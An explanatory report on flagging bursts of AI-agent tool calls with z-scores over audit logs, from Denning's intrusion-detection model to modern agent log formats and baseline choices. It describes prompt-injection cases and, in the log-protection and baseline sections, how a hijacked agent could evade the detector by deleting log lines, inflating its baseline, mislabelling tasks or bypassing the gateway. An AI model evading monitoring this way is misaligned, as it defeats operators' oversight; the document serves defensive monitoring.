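# Detecting Unusual Call Rates by AI Agents with Z-Scores over Audit Logs

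## What the method does and where it comes from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, software that generates text, chooses and carries out actions over several steps. It acts through function calls, also known as tool calls, which are requests to run a named operation such as reading a file or sending an email. The system around the agent keeps an audit log, a time-stamped record of who called what. A call-rate detector uses this log to estimate how often an agent normally calls each function, and it raises an alert when the count for a new minute is far above normal. It measures the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the new count and the average of past counts.

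The log is possible because a language model can't execute anything by itself. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as repeatedly taking in the situation, reasoning about it and acting until it reaches its goal. When the model requests an action, ordinary software looks up the function, runs it and returns the output. That software can write a line to the log each time. *TraceAegis* (2025), a system for spotting abnormal agent behaviour, collects its data at a gateway of this kind because the people running a detector often can't see an agent's prompts or internal reasoning. It uses the input, output and order of the calls, while a rate detector needs only the time, the identity of the agent and the name of the function.

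It matters that the agent doesn't keep this record, because a faulty agent could leave out the calls an investigator needs.

### Twenty minutes of calls

Suppose an agent has access to export_record, a function that copies one customer record out of a database. Over twenty successive minutes the log shows these numbers of calls:

0, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 0, 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 3, 1, 0, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1

These counts are the baseline. If a later minute has 12 calls, the detector compares that number with the baseline to measure how unusual it is.

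The mean is the sum of the counts divided by the number of counts, or 32 / 20 = 1.6 calls a minute. A count of 12 is well above this mean, but it would be ordinary for a function whose count swings between 0 and 30. The standard deviation measures how far the counts usually are from the mean. Calculating it starts with subtracting the mean from each count, squaring each result so that distances above and below the mean don't cancel, and adding up the squares.

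| Calls in the minute | Minutes with that count | Distance from the mean | Distance squared | Squared distance × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1.6 | 2.56 | 7.68 |
| 1 | 7 | −0.6 | 0.36 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 5.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.4 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| Total | 20 | | | 22.80 |

Dividing the total by one less than the number of counts gives 22.80 / 19 = 1.20. The divisor is 19 because the mean came from these same counts, so it lies a little closer to them than the agent's true long-run average does. The smaller divisor makes up for that. The sample standard deviation is the square root of 1.20, or about 1.10.

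The z-score of the new minute is its distance from the mean in units of that deviation:

z = (12 − 1.6) / 1.10 ≈ 9.5

For comparison, the busiest minute of the baseline, with 4 calls, scores about 2.2. A minute with no calls scores about −1.5, the lowest possible score, since a count can't fall below zero. With this baseline, an agent that goes suspiciously quiet therefore produces no strong signal. The detector looks for bursts, meaning minutes with far more calls than expected from the baseline.

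Dividing by the standard deviation lets the same rule apply to many functions. Suppose the same agent also searches the database, on average 10 times a minute with a standard deviation of 3. Twelve searches in a minute score 0.67, which is ordinary, while twelve exports in a minute score 9.5.

A z-score measures distance from the mean, and converting it to a probability requires further assumptions about how the counts are distributed. The score also depends on the baseline. One old burst among the twenty counts would have raised both the mean and the standard deviation, making the score smaller. For this reason, some detectors use a robust z-score, which is based on the median instead.

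### What a burst can mean

The most mundane explanation for twelve exports in a minute is a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of 6,549 agent projects for unbounded loops, which produced 74 potential findings. Of these, 47 involved uncapped retries, uncapped tool calls, or agents that exchange messages without a turn limit. In one case, a virtual-assistant template from NVIDIA, the program decides whether to repeat the loop based on whether the model returned a tool call or usable text, and no budget limits the repeats. The scan counts places in code where a loop could run away, so it can't show how often this happens. A count of function calls would also miss some of these loops. Another of the paper's examples repeatedly asks the language model for output that the program can parse, which runs up a bill without any calls to export_record.

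A hijacked agent is the more alarming possibility. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a mailbox and gets back an email claiming that the search failed and asking it to delete the "Project" folder to clear the cache. If the agent obeys, the log would show only one search and one deletion, too few calls for a rate detector to flag. The detector can catch a hijacking only when the planted instruction takes many calls to carry out, as "export every customer" would.

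The method is best suited to detecting mass copying and mass deletion, where the harm comes from the quantity. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, recommends that operators profile which tools an agent uses and at what rate, learn a separate baseline for each deployment, and set thresholds for spikes in destructive operations and for unusual egress (data leaving the system). Detection still depends on how the agent's functions are designed, because stealing a table produces a burst of calls if the agent must export records one at a time, but only one call if a function can export the whole table.

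An alert is a reason to investigate, but no score can prove that anything went wrong. A z-score of 9.5 means that the minute was very unlike the twenty before it, which may be simply because someone asked the agent for the files of twelve customers. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that some behaviour is anomalous only relative to the intent of the task, a specification or a safety requirement. A count of calls contains none of this information.

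### Denning's intrusion-detection model

The method was first developed to monitor people. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International in California, set it out in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which she presented at a conference in 1986 and published in a journal in 1987. She wanted to catch both break-ins and abuse by people with legitimate accounts. Her hypothesis was that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally, so a monitor could find the violation in the audit records without knowing what the weakness was. The approach depends on that hypothesis, and it fails when an attacker's use looks normal, as with the one-call deletion above.

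The model's small vocabulary applies to agents almost unchanged. *Subjects*, which were originally normally users at terminals, initiate activity on *objects*, which are files, programs and devices. Each audit record names a subject, an action, an object, any error that occurred, the resources consumed and the time. If a user called Smith tries to copy a game into a library directory where he has no write permission, the model splits the command into three records: Smith executes the copy program, reads the source file, and fails to write the destination file. A *profile* describes a subject's normal behaviour towards an object in terms of a measured quantity. In the running example, the subject is the agent, the action is "execute" and the object is export_record.

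One of Denning's measures, the event counter, is the number of audit records of a certain type in a period, such as logins during an hour or password failures during a minute. She proposed several statistical models for deciding whether a new count is abnormal, including the "mean and standard deviation model". This model computes the mean and standard deviation of past observations and flags a new one if it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean, where the operator chooses *d*. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often this can happen by chance. With *d* = 4, the upper limit for the export counts is just under 6 calls a minute. Her shortcut formula for the standard deviation differs slightly from the usual sample formula. It gives 1.16 instead of 1.10 on these counts, and the difference shrinks as the baseline grows.

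One of the profiles she suggested, ExecutionFrequency, counts how often a program runs in a given period and applies the mean and standard deviation model to the count. The method in this report is the same, except that it counts an agent's function calls instead of a person's program runs.

The alternative to learning limits from data is to fix them in advance, which Denning called the operational model. She thought fixed limits were right where experience ties certain values to intrusions. For example, more than 10 password failures in a short time suggests an attempted break-in. Elsewhere she preferred learned limits, for two reasons. Nobody needs to know beforehand what normal activity looks like, because the model works it out from the observations. The limits also depend on each subject's own data, so what is normal for one user can differ considerably from what is normal for another.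 The second reason seems sound to me, and it applies fully to a company that runs a dozen agents on different jobs. The first is slightly overstated, because somebody still has to choose *d*, and past intrusions in the data shape the limits just as legitimate activity does.

Denning acknowledged that unusual activity can also come from users changing tasks, learning new skills or making typing mistakes, from software updates, or from shifts in workload. She was still researching which measures would catch many intrusions with few false alarms (alerts on legitimate activity).

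### From users to programs

SRI built the model as a working system named IDES, which monitored a DEC mainframe at the institute. Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues (1988) report in *IDES* that the first prototype followed three measures per user, stored only means and counts, and compared each measure with its historical mean. Its successor had 36 measures, 25 of them for users. One recorded how many times a user ran each command in a session, so the system could detect someone who used the C compiler much more than usual.

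The designers also worried about how long the counting period should be. They warned that behaviour in a segment as short as a minute may vary so widely that "normal" is hard to establish, while a day is long enough to hide a short burst among hours of ordinary work. They chose the login session for users and the hour for machines. The running example uses a one-minute window, as short as the segments they warned against, and the justification for it depends on the speed of agents.

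In *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component*, Anderson, Lunt and colleagues (1995) used NIDES, the successor to IDES, to profile applications instead of people and detect one program running under the name of another. NIDES included measures of activity volume, but by then SRI had replaced plain z-scores with a comparison of the distributions of a subject's recent and long-term behaviour. Detection improved over three rounds of tuning. However, the tests included only two masquerading programs, so they show that the method can be applied to software but provide little evidence of how reliably it works there.

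### When the subject is an agent

An agent is a program too, but its behaviour depends on the task and the text it reads, so it is less regular than a compiler. It also lacks some of the limits, most obviously on speed, that made people easy to profile. A person who runs twelve exports in a minute is already suspicious, because few people type that fast for long. An agent can make twelve calls in seconds during legitimate work, so the count alone is weaker evidence of a problem. A misbehaving agent can also do more damage in a minute, before anyone sees the alert.

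If the surrounding software allows parallel calls, a model can also request a batch in one step, so twelve exports may result from one decision. Such counts come in clumps, with quiet minutes between them.

Time of day is a much less useful clue for agents than for people. Denning expected an intruder to log in at odd times, and IDES recorded whether each login fell in the day, night or weekend shift. An agent that works through a queue can run at any hour, so an unusual hour isn't suspicious in itself, and an export at three in the morning may be routine. Time of day still has some value because an agent's load can follow the working hours of the people who send it tasks.

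The hardest difference to handle is that an agent's normal behaviour can change abruptly. NIDES typically gave its long-term profiles a half-life of 30 days, so that month-old activity counted half as much as today's. That suits a clerk whose habits drift, but an agent's call rate can change overnight when an operator replaces its language model or gives it a new kind of task. A week after such a change, with steady daily activity, about 85% of the profile's weight would still come from before the change, so the detector would be scoring the agent's new behaviour mostly against its old behaviour.

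## Turning an audit log into call counts

The twenty export counts in the running example came from a log with one line per call. For a bare count, a program needs only the agent, function and time from each line. It also needs the agent's version, to show when an update may have changed the agent's normal rate, and the session (the conversation or job that the call belonged to) and outcome, to help an operator decide which calls to include. A call identifier, a code that ties a request to its reply, is also useful.

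Here are five records from an agent named support-1:

| Time | Agent | Version | Session | Call | Function | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:08 | support-1 | 4.2 | s-81 | c-101 | search_database | success |
| 10:14:11 | support-1 | 4.2 | s-81 | c-102 | export_record | success |
| 10:14:52 | support-1 | 4.2 | s-82 | c-103 | export_record | timeout |
| 10:14:58 | support-1 | 4.2 | s-82 | c-103 | export_record | success |
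| 10:16:03 | support-1 | 4.2 | s-82 | c-104 | export_record | success |

The program drops the seconds from each timestamp, so 10:14:52 becomes 10:14, and then counts the records that share an agent, version, function and minute.

| Minute | search_database | export_record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14 | 1 | 3 |
| 10:15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:16 | 0 | 1 |

The log has no line for 10:15, so the program has to step through every minute of the period and write a zero wherever it finds no records. Otherwise, minutes without calls would be missing from the table. The times should be in UTC, because a log in local time has two 01:30s on the night the clocks go back, and the calls from both would be counted in the same row.

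### What existing formats record

Denning's audit record also has six fields. For counting calls, it lacks only the session and the version, and a version doesn't apply to most of her subjects because they were people. Her resource field is worth keeping even though a call count doesn't use it, because the amount of data moved can reveal a single call that exports a whole table.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes standard names for monitoring data, offers the closest thing to a common format for agents. It represents an operation as a span, a record with start and end times. The attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* include identifiers for the agent, conversation and tool call, along with the agent version and tool name. The operation name `execute_tool` distinguishes function calls from requests to the language model.

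These names are still provisional. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on a vendor's blog, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. The project has already replaced gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. A detector that looks for an old name may find nothing and record zero calls, so it's safer to translate the names into the detector's own fields in one place and raise an error when an expected field is missing.

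A log can follow the conventions and still lack what a detector needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the span for running an agent to carry the agent's identifier only "if applicable", and its version and conversation identifier only when they are available. The same document lists attributes that matter for sampling, which means keeping only some spans to save money. Sampling works for studying slow requests but makes call counts unreliable. If the system keeps one task in ten, with all its spans, a burst of twelve exports in one task has a 90% chance of leaving no record.

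Another place to collect records is the connection between the agent and its tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, to find and call functions on separate servers. In a proposal from the MCP project, the sample request to run get_weather contains a message number, the method tools/call, the function's name, its arguments and a code for tracing. It doesn't include the time or identify the agent, so whatever receives the request must add both.

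*AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an intrusion detector for smart homes built around a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and the MCP servers. For each call, the proxy records an event identifier, the time, the session, the tool, its provider, the status and the length of the result. It doesn't record which agent made the call. That matters little in a home with one agent, but in a company with a dozen, their calls would be counted together. The proxy also writes a different type of record when someone installs a new server, and it adds a record of outgoing traffic when the agent calls a network function such as http_post. A program that counted every line would therefore count installations as calls and each http_post call twice.

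*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a more secure version of MCP, uses a more elaborate format for audit entries. Its sample entry lists the agent, the user it acted for, the session, the task, the tool and the result, and ends with a digital signature.

| Field | Denning | OpenTelemetry | Zhan and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | subject | gen_ai.agent.id | none | agentId |
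| Agent version | none | gen_ai.agent.version | none | none |
| Session | none | gen_ai.conversation.id | session_id | sessionId |
| Function | object | gen_ai.tool.name | tool_name | toolId |
| Outcome | error | error.type, on failure only | status | actionCode |
| Time | time | start and end of the span | ts | timestamp |

The SMCP entry has a gap because it doesn't record the agent's version. When an agent changes significantly, its operator updates a central registry, but the agent keeps its identity code. Two log entries with the same agentId may therefore come from agents with different language models. Before counting calls, an operator who uses this format would have to get the dates of changes from the registry and add the version to each record.

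### Attempts, completions and retries

One of the three export records at 10:14 is a timeout. The count for that minute is three if we count attempts, and two if we count successes or distinct calls.

For a security detector, counting attempts is a better default than counting only successes. If a permission check refuses an agent fifty times in a minute, an operator would want to know, but a count of successes would miss all fifty calls. A call can also time out because the reply was lost after the database copied the record, and a count of successes would miss that copy.

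In her 1987 paper, Denning advised logging sensitive actions when they are attempted, with a second record on completion if the operator also wants resource data. A record written at the request exists even if the system crashes before the action finishes, while a record written at the end can include the error and the resources used. The same approach suits export_record if the program matches the two records by their call identifier and counts them as one call. The program should assign the call to a minute by the time of the request. In the sample messages from Hou and colleagues, the reply comes one second after the request, so using the reply time would move a call that began at 10:17:59 into the next minute.

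A collector that checks only whether a reply arrived can log failed tool calls as successes. OpenObserve, a company that sells monitoring software, points out that an MCP server can report a tool failure inside a reply that counts as successful at the protocol level, with the isError flag set to true.

Retries can greatly change a count. Suppose the agent requests three exports while the database is having problems, and the surrounding program tries each of them four times. Counting every attempt measures the load on the database and gives 12 calls, for a score of 9.5 against the twenty-minute baseline. Counting each request once measures only the model's own requests and gives 3 calls, for a score of 1.3.

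None of OpenTelemetry's generative-AI attributes marks a call as a retry, so the program has to infer retries from the call identifier. When the software around the model repeats a request automatically, it usually reuses the identifier, as with c-103 above. When the model responds to an error by making another request, that request gets a new identifier and should count as a new call. It is sensible to score all attempts, because runaway retries are themselves a problem, and to store the number of distinct calls next to them. Whoever receives the alert can then see, for example, that twelve attempts came from three requests. The baseline has to follow the same counting rule as the new minute for the comparison to be valid.

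An audit log may accidentally record the same call more than once. The agent's framework and its MCP software may each write a span for the call, and a log shipper that loses its connection may send the same batch twice. The program can remove resent copies by record identifier, such as the event identifier in AegisMCP. Removing them by call identifier would also delete genuine retries. When two layers of software write spans for the same call, the simplest remedy is to count only one layer's records.

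### One function, a group or everything

A total over all functions is simple, but busy functions drown out quiet ones. If the example agent's searches (mean 10, standard deviation 3) and exports (mean 1.6, standard deviation 1.10) vary independently, their total has a mean of 11.6 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 1.20) ≈ 3.19. A minute with 10 searches and 12 exports then scores

z = (22 − 11.6) / 3.19 ≈ 3.3

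compared with 9.5 for the exports alone. In practice searches and exports probably rise together, which makes the total more variable and the score lower still.

Counting each function separately has the opposite weakness. Suppose three functions can send customer data out, by exporting, emailing or uploading it, and each has the same baseline as export_record. An agent that calls each of them four times in a minute scores only 2.2 on every function. As a group, the functions have a mean of 4.8 and, again assuming independence, a standard deviation of 1.90, so the 12 calls score 3.8.

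It makes sense to keep a separate count for each of the few functions that can do serious damage, one combined count for functions that can do the same damage in different ways, and a total count to catch loops that spread over many functions. Each extra count adds another chance of a false alarm, though, so an agent with two hundred functions shouldn't automatically get two hundred detectors.

### Fixed and sliding minutes

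The counts so far use fixed minutes, which start when the clock shows zero seconds, so a burst can be split between two of them. Suppose the agent makes 40 evenly spaced searches between 10:14:30 and 10:15:30, and none just before or after. The table shows 20 searches at 10:14 and 20 at 10:15. Against the search baseline, each minute scores (20 − 10) / 3 ≈ 3.3, below a limit of 4. A 60-second window starting at 10:14:30 would include all 40 searches and score (40 − 10) / 3 = 10.

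Counting calls in fixed minutes can reduce the peak count of a one-minute burst by at most half. Any 60-second stretch overlaps at most two fixed minutes, so at least one of them must contain half the calls or more.

A sliding window removes the problem. Each time a call arrives, the program counts the calls in the preceding 60 seconds, so the count reaches 40 at the last of the 40 searches. The program can raise the alert as soon as the count crosses the limit, without waiting for the minute to end. Another version uses less memory by keeping a count for every ten seconds and adding up the latest six. At least one of its windows is within five seconds of lining up with the burst, and that window catches about 37 of the 40 searches.

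Neighbouring sliding windows share most of their calls, so one burst pushes several windows over the limit, and the program must merge them into a single alert. Ordinary traffic is also more likely to cross the limit, because the busiest of six overlapping windows tends to hold more calls than one fixed minute would. An operator who switches from fixed to sliding windows should therefore recheck the limit on past data counted with sliding windows. The extra work is worthwhile when monitoring a dangerous function, but fixed minutes are fine for a weekly report on which agents are getting busier.

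The window could also be shorter. Zhan and colleagues use ten-second windows, but they examine the connections between events as well as the number of events. If we only counted export_record calls, a ten-second window would contain 0.27 calls on average, so most windows would be empty and a single call would look unusual.

### Idle minutes

Those empty windows raise a question that can matter more than any of the choices above. Take an agent that works for one hour a day and calls a function in ten minutes of that hour. In five of those minutes it makes 4 calls, and in the other five it makes 8. How unusual is a minute with 8 calls? By construction it's completely ordinary, since it happens five times a day. The score nevertheless depends heavily on which quiet minutes go into the baseline:

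| Minutes in the baseline | Number | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of an 8-call minute | Calls needed to exceed a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only minutes with calls | 10 | 6 | 2.11 | 0.95 | 15 |
| The working hour | 60 | 1 | 2.40 | 2.9 | 11 |
| The whole day | 1,440 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 15.1 | 3 |

The number of calls is 60 in every row. Adding zeros lowers the mean, and adding a great many also shrinks the standard deviation, because nearly every minute is then close to the mean. With the whole day as the baseline and a limit of 4, the detector would raise an alert every day in each of the ten minutes when the agent does its normal job.

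Denning advised including zero counts so as not to bias the data. She was right about the fifty quiet minutes of the working hour, because the agent was running and could have called the function, so those zeros are information about its normal behaviour. Her advice doesn't settle what to do with the other 1,380 minutes of the day, when the counts were zero because the agent was scheduled to be off.

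For most agents, the baseline should include every minute in which the agent was running, whether or not it made a call. This requires a record of when it ran, such as the start and end of each session. For an agent that waits for work around the clock, the baseline should cover the whole day, because the agent could act at any minute. Leaving out all zeros tests only whether the agent makes unusually many calls in the minutes when it calls the function at all. That suits a function the agent uses in batches, where the size of a batch matters but its timing doesn't. But the baseline then doesn't reflect how often batches occur. If the agent made 6 calls in every minute of its hour, six times its normal total, each minute would score exactly 0.

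Z-scores over call counts don't handle an agent that makes calls when it should be off. A fixed rule that raises an alert for any call outside the scheduled hour works better.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Call counts are accurate only if the log is, and an agent with broad permissions may be able to change the log. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who asks a coding agent to summarise recent GitHub issues, one of which contains hidden instructions. Because the agent runs with the developer's rights to files, the command line and the network, it can read the developer's cloud credentials, send them out and delete the project's history. An agent with those rights could also edit a log file on the same machine.

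An agent that can edit the log could erase a burst by deleting lines. More subtly, it could add a few fake exports every minute for several weeks, raising the baseline until a real burst looked normal. The defence is to have the gateway write the log under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine, and to give the agent no credentials for it. Zhan and colleagues assume that the attacker can't tamper with their collector. That is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a research project, but an operator has to ensure that the log is protected.

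In the design by Hou and colleagues, each audit entry has a signature that makes any later change to its contents detectable, but the signature doesn't show whether other entries have been deleted. To make deletions detectable, the gateway can number the entries or include in each one a short digest of the previous entry. An attacker could still delete the most recent entries without leaving a gap, unless the gateway regularly copies the latest number or digest somewhere else.

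The gateway must also be the only way to reach the function. Zhan and colleagues exclude actions that bypass MCP from what their system is meant to detect. If the example agent has a command line and knows the database password, it can copy every customer record directly while the count for export_record stays at zero. Keeping the password in the gateway prevents this.

### Missing and late records

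Logs also lose records without an attacker's involvement. Suppose the collector fails for ten minutes and the program records a count of zero for each minute. Adding these ten false zeros to the twenty export counts lowers the mean from 1.6 to 1.07 and raises the score of an ordinary 4-call minute from 2.2 to 2.5. The error is small but grows with every outage. A more serious problem is that the detector can't detect unusual call rates during those ten minutes, while its output looks like that of a quiet agent.

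The collector can write a short record, called a heartbeat, once a minute to confirm that it is working. If a minute has a heartbeat but no calls, the program can count it as zero. If the heartbeat is missing, the number of calls is unknown, so the program should leave that minute out of the baseline and warn the operator if the gap continues.

When log delivery recovers after a delay, the late records can raise a false alarm. At 1.6 calls a minute, ten minutes of delayed records contain about 16 exports. If the program groups them by arrival time, they all fall into one minute, which gets a z-score of about 13. Grouping them by call time counts each export in the minute it was made.

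Late records can also hide a burst. If only 4 of 12 exports have arrived when the program scores the minute, the score is 2.2, which is too low to flag. The usual remedy is to wait perhaps thirty seconds before scoring a minute, and to score it again if more records arrive later. The wait should depend on how late records usually are, which the operator can measure by logging each record's arrival time next to the time of the call.

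### How far back the log goes

A baseline can't be longer than the history the operator keeps. The sample tool description from Hou and colleagues gives a minimum retention period of 365 days, but this is an example that operators don't have to follow.

Articles 19 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Exporting customer records doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, and the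 duty won't apply to many agents.

Data protection is often a reason to log less, because function calls can contain personal details. OpenTelemetry warns that the arguments and results of tool calls may be sensitive, and the proxy built by Zhan and colleagues doesn't store message contents by default. A detector can count calls without this content, although an investigator may well want it after an alert.

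An operator can keep the counts longer than the audit records. One function produces 525,600 one-minute counts a year, which take up very little space and contain no customer names. Once the records are gone, though, nobody can split an old minute by session, separate its retries or recount it with a sliding window. Storing ten-second counts, with attempts and distinct calls in separate columns for each agent version, preserves most of those options but takes about six times as many rows.

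## Choosing the baseline

The running example compared the burst with the twenty minutes just before it, all from one agent, and other minutes would have given a different score. An operator with months of stored counts has to decide whose counts to use, whether to separate them by task or time of day, how far back to go, and how to keep the baseline up to date.

### Whose history

The baseline is usually the agent's own history, for the same reason that Denning preferred a separate profile for each user. Javitz and Valdes (1994) allow an exception in *The NIDES Statistical Component* for tightly defined jobs, where a group profile may be enough because everyone uses the computer in essentially the same way.

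Agents fit that exception more often than people do. If a company runs ten copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and functions, and feeds them from one queue, it can pool their per-minute call counts into a single baseline. The baseline then has ten times as much data, and the detector can score a new copy from its first minute. If one copy handles refunds and another handles address changes, they need separate baselines even though their software is identical.

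When an agent works for many employees, its total can look ordinary even if one employee gets it to export far more than colleagues do. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, suggest learning the typical tools, call sequences, data volumes and access times for each user and role, which can reveal such an employee. One person's requests may be too sparse for one-minute counts, though, so a daily count works better.

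Combining agents' call counts, which is different from pooling minutes, makes each agent's burst harder to see. CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), has an optional feature called Insights that looks for unusual call rates. AWS's *Viewing Insights events for trails with the console* describes the baseline as the typical number of calls per minute to one API (here, a named operation, like a function) in one Region of a customer's account. The count includes calls from all the software in the account that uses that API in that Region.

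Suppose ten agents share an account, and each exports records independently at the rate in the running example. Their total has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 1.10 × √10 ≈ 3.46. If one agent makes 12 exports while the other nine make their usual 14.4 between them, the z-score is

z = (26.4 − 16) / 3.46 ≈ 3.0

compared with 9.5 for that agent alone. Insights does list up to five of the identities behind the calls, which helps an investigator after an alert but doesn't make the burst easier to detect. Giving an important agent its own account would.

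### Mixed tasks

Even one agent's history can mix very different kinds of work. Suppose an agent spends 90% of its minutes on look-up tasks, with a mean of 2 calls and a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% go to batch tasks, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5. The mean over all minutes is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts. The average variance within the tasks is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 5² = 3.4. The distance between the tasks' means adds

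0.9 × (2 − 4.8)² + 0.1 × (30 − 4.8)² = 70.56

The total variance is 73.96, so the pooled standard deviation is 8.6. About 95% of the variance comes from switching between tasks, which is normal for this agent.

| Baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of 20 calls during look-up work | Score of 30 calls during batch work | Calls needed to exceed a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 4.8 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 40 |
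| Look-up only | 2 | 1 | 18 | – | 7 |
| Batch only | 30 | 5 | – | 0 | 51 |

The pooled baseline scores a minute with 20 calls during look-up work lower than an average batch minute, even though 20 calls is ten times the usual number for look-up work. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to catch the 20-call minute would also flag nearly every batch minute.

Splitting the baseline requires a task label for each minute, and that label should come from the scheduler or queue that assigned the work. A hijacked agent that could label its own work as "batch" could raise its limit from 6 calls a minute to 50. When the agent runs both kinds of task at once, the program can use the session identifiers to count each kind's calls separately.

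Without task labels, tracking how often each range of call counts occurs is a partial remedy. Javitz and Valdes describe a user who sometimes reads mail, which needs little processor time, and sometimes runs large spreadsheets, which need a lot. Many records with middling processor time would be suspicious, but they wouldn't show up in an average. NIDES therefore sorted values into 32 ranges and tracked how often each occurred. The same approach would flag a minute with 15 calls here, because the agent almost never makes 15 calls in either kind of task. It would miss 30 calls during look-up work, since 30 is a common count overall, whereas a baseline built only from look-up work gives that minute a z-score of 28.

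### Time of day and workload

Some agents also need separate baselines for different times. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to finding anomalies in the company's logs, says to expect activity to rise at the end of a quarter and fall at weekends. It also sorts accounts into normal users, power users, administrators and integration accounts. It warns that an account used for both administration and daily work adds noise, which is another form of the mixed-task problem.

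Each split leaves less data for each baseline. Splitting by hour of the day, by weekday or weekend, and by three kinds of task makes 144 baselines for one function. Two weeks contain four weekend days, so the hour from 03:00 to 04:00 on weekends has 240 minutes of history. If batch work fills 10% of those minutes, the batch baseline for that hour has 24 minutes of data, possibly all from one run.

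Public-health agencies have tested similar splits on the daily patient counts they use to detect outbreaks. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* tried separating weekdays from weekends, lengthening the baseline from 7 days to 14 or 28, and adjusting for the total number of visits. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* tested these changes on New York City data from 2007 to 2009. The weekday split and the longer baselines had little effect on the average gap between predicted and actual counts, so the researchers kept the 7-day baseline and adopted the adjustment for total visits. This result may not carry over to an agent that serves an office, because its calls probably follow a stronger weekly pattern than visits to emergency departments, which are open every day.

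An operator can easily apply the same test by computing the average distance between past counts and their baseline mean, with and without a proposed split. For the mixed-task agent, splitting by task cuts this distance from about 5 calls to about 1 if the counts within each task follow a bell curve. A split that barely reduces the distance isn't worth having less data for each baseline.

Adjusting for total volume also suits agents. If an agent usually makes 1.6 exports a minute across 8 active sessions, it is reasonable to expect 3.2 when 16 sessions are active. The adjustment prevents false alarms on busy days, but it would also hide a fault that opens hundreds of unnecessary sessions, so the number of sessions needs its own baseline.

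### How long the baseline should be

A week contains 10,080 one-minute counts, which is plenty to estimate a standard deviation. If the counts were independent and roughly normally distributed, the typical error in a standard deviation estimated from *n* counts would be about 1/√(2(n − 1)) of its value. That is 16% for the twenty counts in the running example and less than 1% for a week.

Real per-minute call counts are less informative than independent samples would be, because one batch run can fill many consecutive minutes. A week also includes only one Monday and often no month end. The baseline should cover several repetitions of the agent's work cycle, which for office work means at least two or three weeks. For a billing run at the end of each month, the operator would need several months of history or a separate baseline for that job.

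Published advice on baseline length varies. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. CloudTrail Insights calculates a baseline for each day and averages the daily values over about seven days before the unusual activity. Salesforce's example can use up to 180 days of logs, enough to include at least one end of quarter. None of these sources includes a test showing that its choice works better than the alternatives.

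A longer baseline includes older behaviour, so two months of history are of limited use if the operator changed the agent three weeks ago.

### Frozen, rolling and weighted baselines

An operator calculates a frozen baseline once and keeps it. It is easy to audit, and nobody can shift it by gradually raising the agent's call rate. But the agent's normal behaviour changes, and AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. If the detector looks only for bursts, this happens when the agent gets busier. When the agent gets quieter, alerts become rarer and the limit becomes too high without any warning.

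A rolling baseline drops its oldest day whenever it adds a new one. AWS recommends weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and windows of a month or more for stable ones.

NIDES used exponential weighting, which lets old data fade gradually. Once a day, usually around midnight, it multiplied its stored tallies by a fixed factor and added the new day's data. The 30-day half-life corresponds to a factor of 2^(−1/30), or about 0.977. To apply this to call counts, the detector stores three numbers for each function: the weighted number of minutes *N*, the weighted sum of the counts *S*, and the weighted sum of the squared counts *Q*. Each night it updates them as follows:

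new N = 0.977 × old N + today's number of minutes

new S = 0.977 × old S + today's sum of counts

new Q = 0.977 × old Q + today's sum of squared counts

The mean is then S / N, and the variance is Q / N minus the square of the mean.

Javitz and Valdes preferred this to a rolling window because it saved storage and computing time, needed no arbitrary boundary between past and present, and made older behaviour count less. The storage saving matters little now for one-minute counts. An operator who keeps only the method's three running totals can't take out a bad day later. Keeping the daily totals as well solves this.

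How quickly a baseline adapts depends mostly on its length or half-life. The table shows the share of each baseline's weight that still comes from data before a sudden change, assuming a long history and steady daily activity.

| Baseline | 7 days after the change | 14 days after | 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rolling, 7 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rolling, 28 days | 75% | 50% | 0% |
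| Weighted, half-life of 7 days | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Weighted, half-life of 30 days | 85% | 72% | 50% |

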